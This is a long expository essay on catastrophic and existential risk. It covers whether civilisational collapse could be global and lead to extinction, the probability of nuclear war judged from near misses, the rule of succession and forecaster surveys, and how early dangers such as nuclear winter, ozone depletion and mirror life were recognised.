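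Scholars disagree about whether large wars have become less likely since 1945. There were 19 wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five from 1940 to 2003. Clauset simulated histories in which the risk of such wars never changed, and 62 per cent of them had a period at least that peaceful. He calculates that this lower rate would have to last about another hundred years to be clearly more than luck. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) reviews work by other researchers who found signs of a change around 1950. Clauset's result does not rule out such a change, because a test with so few large wars could easily miss a moderate fall in the risk.

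### Can a collapse spread to the whole world?

When Cahokia and Rome fell, people elsewhere either hardly noticed or carried on as before. A worldwide collapse would need many regions to fail together, so its probability depends mostly on what connects them. If the world had ten regions, each with an independent 1 in 10 chance of collapsing in a given century, the chance that all ten would collapse in that century would be 1 in 10 billion. If there was also a 1 in 100 chance of a shock that would bring down every region, the chance of a worldwide collapse would be about 1 in 100, and the risks to single regions would hardly affect it. Ancient history gives us some idea of the regional risks but almost no idea of the chance of a shared shock.

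Kemp thinks that modern connections make such a shock more likely. According to his publisher, Penguin, he thinks a future collapse will probably be "global, swift and irreversible". About two-thirds of the world's food energy comes from wheat, rice and maize, so a single crop disease could affect many countries. His closest ancient example is the eastern Mediterranean around 1200 BC, where Egypt, Mycenaean Greece and their neighbours depended on each other for trade. That network collapsed within a century. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that Kemp and his co-authors also point to the financial crisis of 2007–2008 and to Covid-19, both of which spread from one country to most of the world.

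These examples support the opposite argument too. Egypt survived the crisis of 1200 BC, though it was weaker afterwards. Covid-19 reached every continent, but food trade continued and vaccines crossed borders too. Neither the pandemic nor the financial crisis brought down a major state. Marten Scheffer, who led the study of ageing states, says in Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) that modern technology and international economic cooperation may have a stabilising effect. A country whose harvest fails can now buy grain from another continent, which no Bronze Age kingdom could do.

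Both arguments can be right, for shocks of different sizes. An essay on the website Brewminate describes this pattern in finance, where links between banks absorb losses up to a point, then spread them. Trade helps when one region is short of food and others have some to spare. It helps much less if every region is short at once, and countries that depended on imports are then worse off than if they had never traded. Modern societies may therefore suffer fewer local collapses than ancient ones but face a higher risk of a global one.

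### Could the survivors feed themselves?

Luisa Rodriguez asks in an EA Forum essay whether humanity would die out within a generation if civilisation collapsed everywhere. She considers three catastrophes, starting from a population of 8 billion.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Her judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
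| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and severe cooling | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, perhaps with biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

In the mildest case, Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere, since 4 billion people could probably keep food, water and power systems running in some places. Several experts disagree because modern supply chains have little slack. One commenter on the essay thought workers would stay at home during such a deadly pandemic and industry would stop.

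If industry did stop, the food in shops and warehouses would feed billions of people for a few months to a year. Rodriguez expects people to fight over it, and many to starve, until the population was small enough for the land to support. But between 1 and 2 billion people are subsistence farmers, and she thinks at least a tenth of those who survived could keep growing food without outside supplies. Others could learn to farm while the stocks lasted.

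Rodriguez takes seriously the evidence that survival skills are hard to learn. John Franklin's expedition of more than a hundred men died in the Arctic because they did not know how to hunt there, though the Inuit had lived in the region for centuries. Expeditions also starved in Australia and Florida, where food was much easier to find. Rodriguez replies that survivors today would have knives, matches and books, and she found most of the knowledge those explorers lacked in a popular survival guide. But survivors who had read about a skill might still be unable to use it, so the farmers are the stronger part of her case.

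Rodriguez expects between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of people to survive the famine and fighting after a nuclear war, even one with severe cooling.

With only 800,000 survivors, hunger would matter less because the remaining food would in theory last at least fifty years, though much of it would spoil long before then. The greater danger is that people would be too scattered to form a group large enough to last. Rodriguez puts the smallest group that could sustain itself without serious inbreeding at 100 to 1,000 people. If the survivors lived in bands of ten spread evenly over the world's land, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. She thinks many would do so within a generation, unless fear of disease kept them apart.

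Rodriguez's main reason for optimism is that every group would have to die out for humanity to go extinct. Suppose the 800,000 people lived in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group had a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If their fates were independent, the chance that all of them died out would be 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000 and the same 99 per cent chance for each, it would be 0.99^80, or 45 per cent. Rodriguez thinks the highest plausible figure for a group of 10,000 is 90 per cent, which would lower the chance that all 80 died out to about 1 in 5,000.

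The weak point, as Rodriguez acknowledges, is the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. If there were a 1 in 100 chance of something that killed every group, such as a persistent disease, the risk of extinction would be at least 1 in 100 however many groups there were. The survivors might also all live in one habitable region, where a single drought or war could reach them all. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

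### Would they rebuild?

Rodriguez does not estimate the chance that survivors would never recover, or the chance that a second catastrophe would kill them later. Past societies that collapsed often got help from outside, which would not be available after a worldwide collapse. For example, the Greeks lost writing after the Mycenaean palaces fell, and centuries later they adapted an alphabet from the Phoenicians.

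However, people can build civilisations without neighbours to copy. Farming and cities arose independently in several parts of the world, and survivors would start with domesticated crops, scrap metal and books. But miners have already taken the coal and ore that were easiest to reach, and some modern crops may grow badly without fertiliser. According to Read Write Respond's *Are we on the road to civilisation collapse?*, Kemp has compared civilisation to a "rungless ladder", where a society that has climbed too high may not survive a fall. The comparison applies more to city-dwellers who have forgotten how to farm than to subsistence farmers. Eventual recovery seems more likely than not, because civilisations have arisen independently several times. But they all arose in an unusually stable climate, and nobody has seen people rebuild after the collapse of an industrial world.

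A slow recovery would leave people exposed to natural disasters for longer. If it took 10,000 years and the yearly risk was at the upper limit of 1 in 87,000, the chance of extinction would be about 11 per cent. At the rate that the lifespans of other human species suggest, about 1 in 900,000 per year, it would be about 1 per cent. A few thousand people in a poisoned or overhunted landscape would face a higher risk than that. They might also face leftover weapons, and if their descendants rebuilt, they could invent the same weapons again.

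### How collapse can be common and extinction rare

For a collapse to end in extinction, several things must happen in turn, and the probabilities multiply:

(chance of worldwide collapse) × (chance that it leaves fewer than a million people) × (chance that they all die out).

Suppose these probabilities are 1 in 10 per century, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Multiplying them gives 1 in 10,000 per century, or about 1 in a million per year. If the 205 states that Kemp counts today lasted only as long as pre-modern ones, one of them would end about every nineteen months. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the end of one state isn't enough to count as even the first step.

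These probabilities are only illustrative, and errors in them multiply too. If each were three times too low, the result would be 27 times too low, and the risk would be about 1 in 370 per century. Each probability also depends on the step before it. An engineered disease that caused a worldwide collapse would be more likely than a financial crisis to leave few survivors, and it might keep killing them afterwards.

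*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* contains a similar calculation for attacks with biological weapons. It assumes one attack per year and a power law for the number of deaths, which gives each attack a 0.000014 chance of killing more than 5 billion people. If a tenth of those disasters led to extinction, the risk would be about 1 in 700,000 per year. The arithmetic is correct, but the calculation extrapolates from attacks that killed a handful of people to one that kills most of humanity. No attack so far has come close to killing a million people, so the result depends on what engineered diseases could do, which we can't learn from past attacks.

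## What do eighty years with nuclear weapons tell us about the risk?

By late 2026 humanity had lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years without dying out, and no two countries had fought a nuclear war. This shows little more than that the risk was not extremely high. Given this record, the yearly chance of nuclear war could have been as low as 1 in 10,000 or as high as 1 in 50. To estimate the risk more precisely, researchers have to judge how close the crises and false alarms since 1945 came to war, and what a war would have done.

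### What 81 years of survival rule out

The survival formula used to set an upper limit on natural risk depends only on the length of the record. For 81 years instead of 200,000, that limit is 2.303 / 81, or about 2.8 per cent a year. At that rate, humanity would have had only a 1 in 10 chance of surviving from July 1945 until now, so higher rates are hard to believe. The corresponding limit for natural risk is 1 in 87,000 per year, about 2,500 times lower.

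A yearly risk of 2.8 per cent is about 94 per cent per century, so this limit excludes very little. Million Year View, a newsletter that has summarised Ord's book, calls the record compatible with a risk of 50 per cent per century. At that level, humanity would have had a 57 per cent chance of surviving 81 years, compared with 99 per cent if the risk was 1 per cent per century. Someone who thought these two levels equally likely in 1945 should now give the lower one a probability of about 63 per cent.

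The same arithmetic applies to nuclear war, where observation selection effects matter much less because most nuclear wars would leave people alive to record them. As with natural risk, the arithmetic limits only the average risk, so the chance of nuclear war in 1962 could have been many times higher than that limit.

### The rule of succession

Forecasters often want a single estimate rather than a limit. Many use the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. It assumes that every possible yearly chance, from 0 to 100 per cent, is equally likely. If an event has not happened in *n* years, its estimated chance of happening in the next year is 1 in *n* + 2. After 81 years without a nuclear war, the estimate is 1 in 83, or 1.2 per cent.

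Each further year of peace would lower the figure slightly. The chance of a hundred more years without a nuclear war is therefore

82/83 × 83/84 × … × 181/182 = 82/182 = 0.45,

and the chance of at least one war is 55 per cent.

The rule also gives 55 per cent for extinction, because extinction has not happened in those 81 years either. But a nuclear war can leave survivors, so extinction by nuclear war is less likely than nuclear war. The rule would also give 55 per cent for a nuclear war that begins on a Tuesday, although that is less likely than a nuclear war that begins on any day.

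The fault lies in the rule's starting assumption, which gives every event a 50 per cent chance of happening in the first year. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that this usually makes unprecedented events look too likely, and recommends starting from a lower figure. If the first-year chance is 1 in *N*, the yearly chance after *n* years without the event becomes 1 in *n* + *N*. Someone who started at 1 in 100 for nuclear war would have put the chance of a war within a century at 50 per cent in 1945 and would put it at 36 per cent now. Someone who started at 1 in 10,000 for extinction would have put the chance at 1 per cent per century in 1945 and would still put it at 1 per cent. For an event that seemed unlikely from the start, 81 years without it hardly change the estimate, which comes almost entirely from the starting figure.

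The rule's answer can also depend on the unit of time. After one year without the event, it gives a 1 in 3 chance of the event in the next year if we count in years, but almost 1 in 2 if we count in days. Sevilla and Erdil propose a correction in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. After 81 years the unit makes little difference, but the choice of starting year still matters a lot.

| Count begins in | Because of | Full years without nuclear war | Chance of one in the next 100 years |
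|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | The first atomic bombs | 81 | 55% |
| 1949 | The first Soviet bomb | 77 | 56% |
| 1991 | The end of the Cold War | 35 | 74% |
| 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 4 | 95% |

There is a case for each of these dates. Before 1949 only one country had the bomb, so no two countries could have fought each other with it. Someone who thinks the world changed in 2022 has almost no record to use, so the rule gives a figure close to its starting assumption. For extinction, one could even start from the origin of *Homo sapiens*, which would give a risk of about 1 in 2,000 for the next century, but almost all of those years passed without nuclear weapons.

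The estimate also depends on whether the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki counts as a nuclear war. Beres (2026), in *The difficulty of predicting a nuclear war*, thinks it does not, because the United States used the bombs in an otherwise conventional war. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, count the Second World War as the one nuclear war so far. Counting 1945 as a year with a nuclear war raises the estimated chance of one in the next hundred years from 55 to 80 per cent.

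A long peace is some evidence against a high rate of nuclear war. Engineers also estimate the chance of accidents that have never happened by studying the failures that would lead to them, and for nuclear war the closest equivalent is the record of near misses. Beres therefore goes too far when he concludes that nobody can predict nuclear war scientifically, on the grounds that probabilities must come from the frequency of past events.

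### The Cuban Missile Crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy announced this on television on 22 October and promised a full attack on the Soviet Union if anyone fired a nuclear missile from Cuba at a country in the Americas. Two days later the US Navy began blockading the island, and American nuclear forces went to DEFCON 2, the alert level just below nuclear war.

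Kennedy's advisers drew up plans to invade Cuba without knowing what the troops would meet. According to Ord, the Soviet Union had 158 nuclear warheads in Cuba, more than 90 of them for tactical weapons that could have destroyed an invasion fleet. The National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) reports that the warheads arrived on 4 October and left on 1 December, and that American intelligence never detected them there.

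The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had at first let his commander in Cuba decide when to fire the tactical weapons. After Kennedy's speech he forbade anyone to use them without his permission, but he came to fear that his officers would disobey. On 27 October a Soviet general disobeyed him by shooting down an American spy plane. Kennedy had agreed to attack Cuba immediately if this happened, but he changed his mind. The next morning Khrushchev announced that he would remove the missiles.

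On the same Saturday, American warships found the Soviet submarine B-59 near the blockade line and dropped small depth charges to make it surface. The ships' crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. In Ord's account, the submarine had lost radio contact, the temperature inside was at least 45 °C, and some of the crew had fainted. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have started and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On the flotilla's other three submarines, the agreement of those two officers would have been enough to fire it. But B-59 also carried the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused and calmed Savitsky down.

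Other accounts are less dramatic. Baum and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which Savitsky was angry but never close to firing. Arkhipov played down both the danger and his own role, according to the National Security Archive. He described a moment on the surface when an American aircraft's searchlights blinded the men on the bridge. He feared that the captain would dive on instinct and that, once under water, nobody would stop to ask whether the plane had been shooting at the submarine or only near it. The National Security Archive still thinks Savitsky came close to using the torpedo, although it calls many retellings sensationalist. In both versions, a few exhausted men had a nuclear weapon and very little information, but the versions differ on how many further steps separated the men from firing it.

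Shortly after the crisis, Kennedy told an adviser that the chance of nuclear war had been "somewhere between one out of three, and even". Paul Nitze, who advised him during the crisis, put the chance at 10 per cent and thought the other advisers would have put it higher. Neither man knew about the tactical warheads or B-59. Ord thinks both estimates were somewhat too high given what the men knew at the time, but about right once we include what they did not know.

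### A false alarm in 1979

The Cuban crisis grew out of a real conflict, but an error could also start a war. At 3 a.m. one day in 1979, screens at four American command centres showed a large number of Soviet warheads approaching. If the attack was real, the United States had only minutes to launch its missiles before losing most of them. Officers checked the raw data from the early-warning systems and found no sign of an attack. Someone had accidentally fed a realistic simulation of a Soviet strike into the live system.

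This alarm ended because people checked it against independent evidence. Four years later, on 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. That alarm ended because the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, suspected a fault and did not pass the report on. Tegmark (2015), in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, points out that Petrov was breaking protocol, and that a computer in his place would have followed it.

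### Luck or working safeguards?

On 24 January 1961, two nuclear bombs fell from an American aircraft over North Carolina. 80,000 Hours reports that five of the six safety devices on one of them failed. The accident can be read as evidence that a disaster was close, since only one device prevented it, or as evidence that fitting several safety devices worked.

Scholars disagree in much the same way about the whole period. Patricia Lewis and others argue in a 2014 study that many incidents came quite close to nuclear war, while Bruno Tertrais argues in a 2017 article that none did. Baum and colleagues, who contrast these two views, list 60 historical incidents and group the possible causes of nuclear war into 14 scenarios. They decline to estimate a probability because they think it would involve too much guesswork.

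We can learn something about the risk from the number of incidents, even without judging each one. If all 60 had carried an independent 10 per cent chance of war, the chance of avoiding war would have been about 1 in 500. With a 1 per cent chance each, it would have been 55 per cent. The average incident therefore probably had less than about a 4 per cent chance of leading to war. But an average of 1 per cent over some seventy years would still mean a yearly risk of around 0.8 per cent. That average would also be consistent with one crisis having a 1 in 3 chance of leading to war, if most of the others were nearly harmless.

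Many reported close calls with nuclear war were probably less close than they sound. Some lists count accidents with nuclear weapons as near-wars. Million Year View says that the Cold War brought the world astonishingly close to nuclear war more than 32 times, but its source is a US Defense Department list of such accidents. A bomb that falls from a plane in peacetime could kill many people without starting a war. Other reports have little evidence to support them. John Bordne, a former missile technician, says that crews on the Japanese island of Okinawa received launch orders by mistake in October 1962, but others dispute this and nobody has released official records of it.

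The number of safeguards left also matters. If an error can cause a war only when three independent safeguards all fail, and each fails one time in ten, the chance that the error leads to war is 1 in 1,000. If only one safeguard is left, the chance is 1 in 10. In 1979 officers still had the raw data to check, and after that a president would have had to order a launch. In October 1962 the safeguards were not independent, because the same crisis put pressure on all of them. A false alarm that week would have looked much more plausible than one in a quiet year, and the people judging it would have been more tired and afraid.

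Tertrais's reading therefore seems right for most of the incidents but wrong for October 1962. Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted to avoid war, which is a real safeguard, but neither controlled the general who shot down the plane or the officers on B-59.

### From crisis to extinction

Researchers can estimate the chance of nuclear war by dividing the path to it into stages and estimating each in turn. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) uses four stages: peace, crisis, conflict and nuclear use. India and Pakistan reached the conflict stage in 2025, but neither used a nuclear weapon. They attacked each other with aircraft, missiles and drones, the first time nuclear-armed countries had done so on a large scale.

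Governments make such estimates too. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence agencies thought in 2022 that there was a 50 per cent chance Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces surrounded its troops in Kherson. Bunn says the condition was a Ukrainian threat to Crimea. Russia withdrew from Kherson before its troops could be trapped there, so nobody knows whether the estimate was accurate.

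The most detailed attempt to estimate the risk in stages shows how quickly errors at each stage build up. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), 36 specialists and skilled forecasters considered imaginary crises between the United States and China, Russia or North Korea. Each crisis began with 25 deaths and could pass five further thresholds: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, the adversary's use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear attack on a US state. Estimating the chance of each step at 10 per cent gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching the last threshold, while estimating it at 1 per cent gives a chance of 1 in 10 billion.

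For one of the crises with China, the highest estimate of the probability of an attack on a US state was about 100 billion billion times the lowest. Most participants were fairly sure which route a crisis would take if it escalated fully, but together they named at least five different routes in every scenario. Specialists and forecasters disagreed as much within their own groups as between them. In about two-thirds of cases, though, their figures implied that a nuclear war was more likely to stop after the first use than to escalate fully. This matters because only a very large war could threaten humanity.

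*What Are the Odds* (2018) applies Bayes's theorem to three pathways to nuclear war and finds their combined probability "quite high".

To estimate the risk of extinction in 1962, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues multiply the lower of Kennedy's odds of war, 1 in 3, by an assumed 0.1 per cent chance that a war would cause extinction. The result, 1 in 3,000, is more than four times their most conservative limit on natural risk, 1 in 14,000 per year, but this compares the most dangerous year since 1945 with a long-run average. Spread over all 81 years, the risk from 1962 averages about 1 in 240,000 per year, which is below even their stricter limit of 1 in 87,000. Three such crises would bring the average above the stricter limit, and eighteen would bring it above 1 in 14,000.

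Ord's best guess is that natural risk is about 1 in a million per year. The Cuban crisis alone would have made the average annual risk since 1945 about four times that.

However, the assumed 0.1 per cent may be too high. Luke Oman, who co-wrote one of the main nuclear winter studies, put the chance of extinction at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 even if a war sent 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. With his higher figure, the risk in 1962 falls to 1 in 30,000. Averaged over the 81 years, that is lower than Ord's guess for natural risk.

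### What forecasters expect

Several groups have asked experts how likely nuclear war is. In the largest survey, reported in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions) how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median specialist said 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. A sample of the American public said 10 per cent.

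They also list earlier surveys, including one by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in 1997 and one by Senator Richard Lugar in 2005. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 forecasters about nuclear war and other dangers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* The table gives the median answers as yearly chances.

| Survey | Event | Specialists | Superforecasters |
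|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar, 2005 | A nuclear attack | 2.2% | not asked |
| Tetlock, 1997 | Nuclear weapons in combat | 0.68% | not asked |
| Tournament, 2022 | A nuclear weapon kills over 1,000 people | 0.61% | 0.54% |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million | about 0.25% | about 0.05% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity | about 0.11% | about 0.05% |

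Unlike Laplace's rule, the forecasters generally gave lower figures for worse events. The absence of a nuclear attack since August 1945 is some evidence against their highest figures. If the chance of an attack had been 2.2 per cent every year, the chance of having none from then until now would have been only 17 per cent. At 0.05 per cent a year, it would have been 96 per cent. But the lack of an attack does not clearly show that Lugar's experts were wrong, because they gave only a 20 per cent chance of one within ten years.

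The specialists also did not expect the risk to stay constant. The median participant in the 2024 survey thought fighting between Russia and NATO would triple it. The specialists put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25 per cent, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk. They also thought six policies, including a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis, would together halve the risk.

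There is reason to doubt such numbers, because forecasters normally improve by comparing their predictions with what happens, and there have been almost no nuclear attacks to compare with. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their answers ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion.

Williams and colleagues reply that expressing probabilities in words is worse than using numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military chiefs thought it had a 30 per cent chance of success, but told Kennedy it had "a fair chance". He reportedly took this to mean the odds were good.

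Forecasts of extinction are less reliable still. In the 2022 tournament, the median specialist gave a 0.55 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.07 per cent. The median estimates that nuclear war would kill a tenth of humanity by then were 8 per cent for specialists and 4 per cent for superforecasters. Dividing one median by another is crude, but it suggests that specialists thought about 7 per cent of wars that deadly would end or nearly end humanity, and superforecasters about 2 per cent. Those shares are far above the 0.1 per cent in Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' example, and hard to reconcile with famine models in which about a billion people are still alive and fed two years after the worst war.

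80,000 Hours is more optimistic. It puts the chance of nuclear war in the next hundred years at 20 to 50 per cent, but the existential risk from it at only about 1 in 10,000. On those figures, the chance that a nuclear war would be an existential catastrophe is between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 2,000.

### Ord's estimate for the twentieth century

Ord bases his figure of about 1 in 100 for the twentieth century mainly on the history of near misses, above all the Cuban Missile Crisis, and on the possibility that nuclear winter would turn a war into a worldwide famine. He did not calculate it. He writes that the risks are too complex to model and have no precedent from which to take a frequency. He gives a number anyway because a phrase such as "a grave risk" could mean anything from 1 to 99 per cent.

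Almost all of the 1 in 100 risk that Ord guesses for the century must fall after 1945, since his figure for natural risk is much smaller. If the chance of a full-scale nuclear war between 1945 and 2000 was between 1 in 3 and 1 in 2, then 2 to 3 per cent of such wars would have to end in extinction or permanent collapse to produce that risk. A share that high is possible, especially with the arsenals of the 1980s, but the near misses cannot support it, because they are evidence only about the chance of war. If the true share was 0.1 per cent, the risk for the century was between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 3,000, or 20 to 30 times lower than his guess.

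We also cannot use the years without a catastrophe to tell which of these figures is correct, because survival was very likely under both. Humanity had a 99 per cent chance of reaching the year 2000 if the risk was 1 in 100, and a 99.97 per cent chance if it was 1 in 3,000.

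## Can we tell in advance when a technology will become able to cause extinction?

People sometimes see a danger coming, but nobody has found a reliable way to predict when it will arrive. Physicists warned the US government about atomic bombs in 1939, six years before anyone exploded one. Scientists realized only about 25 years after nuclear arsenals had grown large enough that smoke from burning cities might cause a worldwide famine. Biologists are now warning about an organism that doesn't exist yet. Some other fears went away once physicists had done the calculations.

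### From the idea to the danger

A technology usually becomes dangerous in stages. Someone has the idea, someone makes it work, and later there may be enough of it to harm the whole world. People can recognise the danger before, during or after these stages. The dates below are approximate. "Dangerous scale" means enough to do severe damage worldwide, because nobody has shown that any of the first three technologies could kill everyone.

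| Technology | Idea | Working technology | Dangerous scale | Danger recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission weapons | 1914 in fiction, 1939 in government | 1945 | 1950s | 1939 as a weapon, 1945 as a threat to civilisation |
| Smoke from nuclear war | As above | 1945 | Late 1950s, on high estimates of soot | 1982–1983 |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | 1928 | Early 1930s | About 1980 | 1974 |
| Mirror life | Late nineteenth century | Not yet | Not yet | 1992 in brief, 2024 in detail |

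In August 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter for Albert Einstein to send to President Franklin Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb. According to *The Cosmos in Your Pocket* (2007), no laboratory experiment had yet indicated that nuclear reactions could proceed at the temperatures and densities an explosion needs. The letter correctly anticipated the bomb but underestimated its uses, suggesting that one bomb carried by boat might destroy a port and that such bombs might be too heavy for aircraft.

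The Carnegie Endowment contrasts mirror life with nuclear weapons because nuclear weapons were already available and in use when experts raised the alarm. That contrast is too sharp, since Szilard and Einstein warned Roosevelt about nuclear weapons in a 1939 letter, before any had been built, although their concern was a German bomb, not human extinction.

The date when a risk was recognized also depends on who had to recognize it. The public learned to fear worldwide fallout in 1954, but in *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (1947), Reines, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had already estimated the radioactivity that many nuclear explosions would leave in the air. He thought his estimate was probably accurate only to within a factor of 20, and he left it to meteorologists to determine how well air mixes between the hemispheres.

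The danger from smoke went unnoticed for longer, although recognizing it required no secret knowledge. Firestorms had burned Hamburg in 1943 and Hiroshima in 1945, and scientists had long known that volcanic eruptions can cool the climate. Most people who studied nuclear war were thinking about blast and radiation.

The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer were meant to make people safer. In 1928 chemists working for General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, to replace the poisonous gases in refrigerators. CFCs do not burn and hardly react with anything, but this stability also lets them last long enough to reach the stratosphere. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that sunlight there would break them apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. British scientists reported in 1985 that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Molina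 and Rowland had recognised the danger before CFCs did much damage, but nobody had predicted the hole over Antarctica.

Governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987. In a 2009 simulation by the NASA scientist Paul Newman and his colleagues, a world without any limits lost about two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. That would have been a disaster for farming, though probably not the end of humanity. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, thought the world was lucky that industry had built its refrigerants around chlorine rather than bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently. With bromine, he argued, there would have been an ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it.

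In these cases, people recognised the danger anywhere from more than a decade before it reached a worldwide scale to about 25 years after. Four cases are too few to establish the typical lag. The table also leaves out any danger that nobody has recognised yet, so the true record of foresight may be worse than it appears.

### A warning before the organism exists

Mirror life would be an organism built from mirror images of the molecules in known living things. Many of these molecules differ from their mirror images as a left hand differs from a right. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they may fail to stop a mirror bacterium, and so may the natural predators of bacteria. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, 38 scientists wrote that they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial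 fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They recommended that nobody create such organisms unless compelling evidence of safety emerges.

The idea of mirror life is much older than the warning about it. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) traces the idea to the French chemist Louis Pasteur, who wondered in the nineteenth century what would happen if one could reverse the molecules of life. In 1992 a team made the first mirror-image protein, and chemists at Purdue University briefly pointed out that a mirror organism would be immune to attack by normal life, but few people followed this up. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were among their favourites. John Glass, who was there, recalled that everybody thought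 the idea was cool and that there were no immunologists or infectious disease specialists in the room.

At about the same time, the biologist Kevin Esvelt began to study the risks with money from the charity Open Philanthropy. In 2022 he described his worries to the microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman took the question to ecologists and immunologists, and each of them noticed something they had not considered before. Chemists had not known how far biologists had got with building cells, biologists had not known how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become, and neither group had thought much about immunity, so the danger became clear only when people shared what they knew. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) also reports that scientists had discussed the risks informally for decades before anyone assessed them thoroughly.

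Earlier alarms such as Churchill's came from people who gained something by raising them. Several of those who signed the 2024 warning about mirror bacteria had hoped to make the bacteria themselves, and most of the group were sceptical at first. A warning is better evidence when the people giving it have to abandon their own research than when it helps them make a political case. The 2024 warning still isn't decisive, because the group relied on theory and on experiments with separate molecules. The most direct test would be to make the organism, which the group wants to prevent.

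Other scientists doubt the danger. In BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, says that mirror versions of short protein fragments have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should still work. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas told Ornes that mirror life was "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, though he wants people to keep studying it. These objections make it less likely that a mirror bacterium would be unstoppable, but a partial immune response in some animals would not protect every species that people depend on.

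As of late 2026, nobody had reported a mirror organism that can reproduce. Adamala and colleagues wrote in December 2024 that the ability to make one was probably at least a decade away. Nearly two years later, in November 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) gave a range of 10 to 30 years, so the earliest date was still a decade away. Progress may have been slower than expected, but more likely "a decade" is a round number too imprecise to use as a forecast.

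Governments have begun to act on the warning. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for international limits well before the technology becomes feasible, and Ornes reports that UNESCO has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. It does not make privately funded work illegal, which would take an act of Congress or further regulation. Agencies have until January 2027 to write their detailed rules.

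Mirror life differs from the other entries in the table because it copies itself, so a single microbe might threaten the world, whereas a single atomic bomb could not. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, warn that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. If they are right, a policy of waiting for the technology to work and then watching how it spreads would start too late.

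### Would the first bomb set fire to the air?

The physicists who built the atomic bomb faced a similar problem in 1942, because they feared a danger that would have arrived all at once and that they could not test for safely. Edward Teller had suggested that the heat of a fission explosion might make nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat and spreading the reaction around the world. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he took the idea to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who later headed the bomb project's theoretical division.

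The physicists could answer the question without predicting the whole explosion, because a fire spreads only if the burning part makes heat faster than it loses it. Air is mostly nitrogen, so they needed to compare the energy that fusing nitrogen nuclei would release with the energy that the hot gas would lose as radiation. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the comparison in a 1946 report. They found that more energy would be lost than released at every temperature, even though they had deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen reacts.

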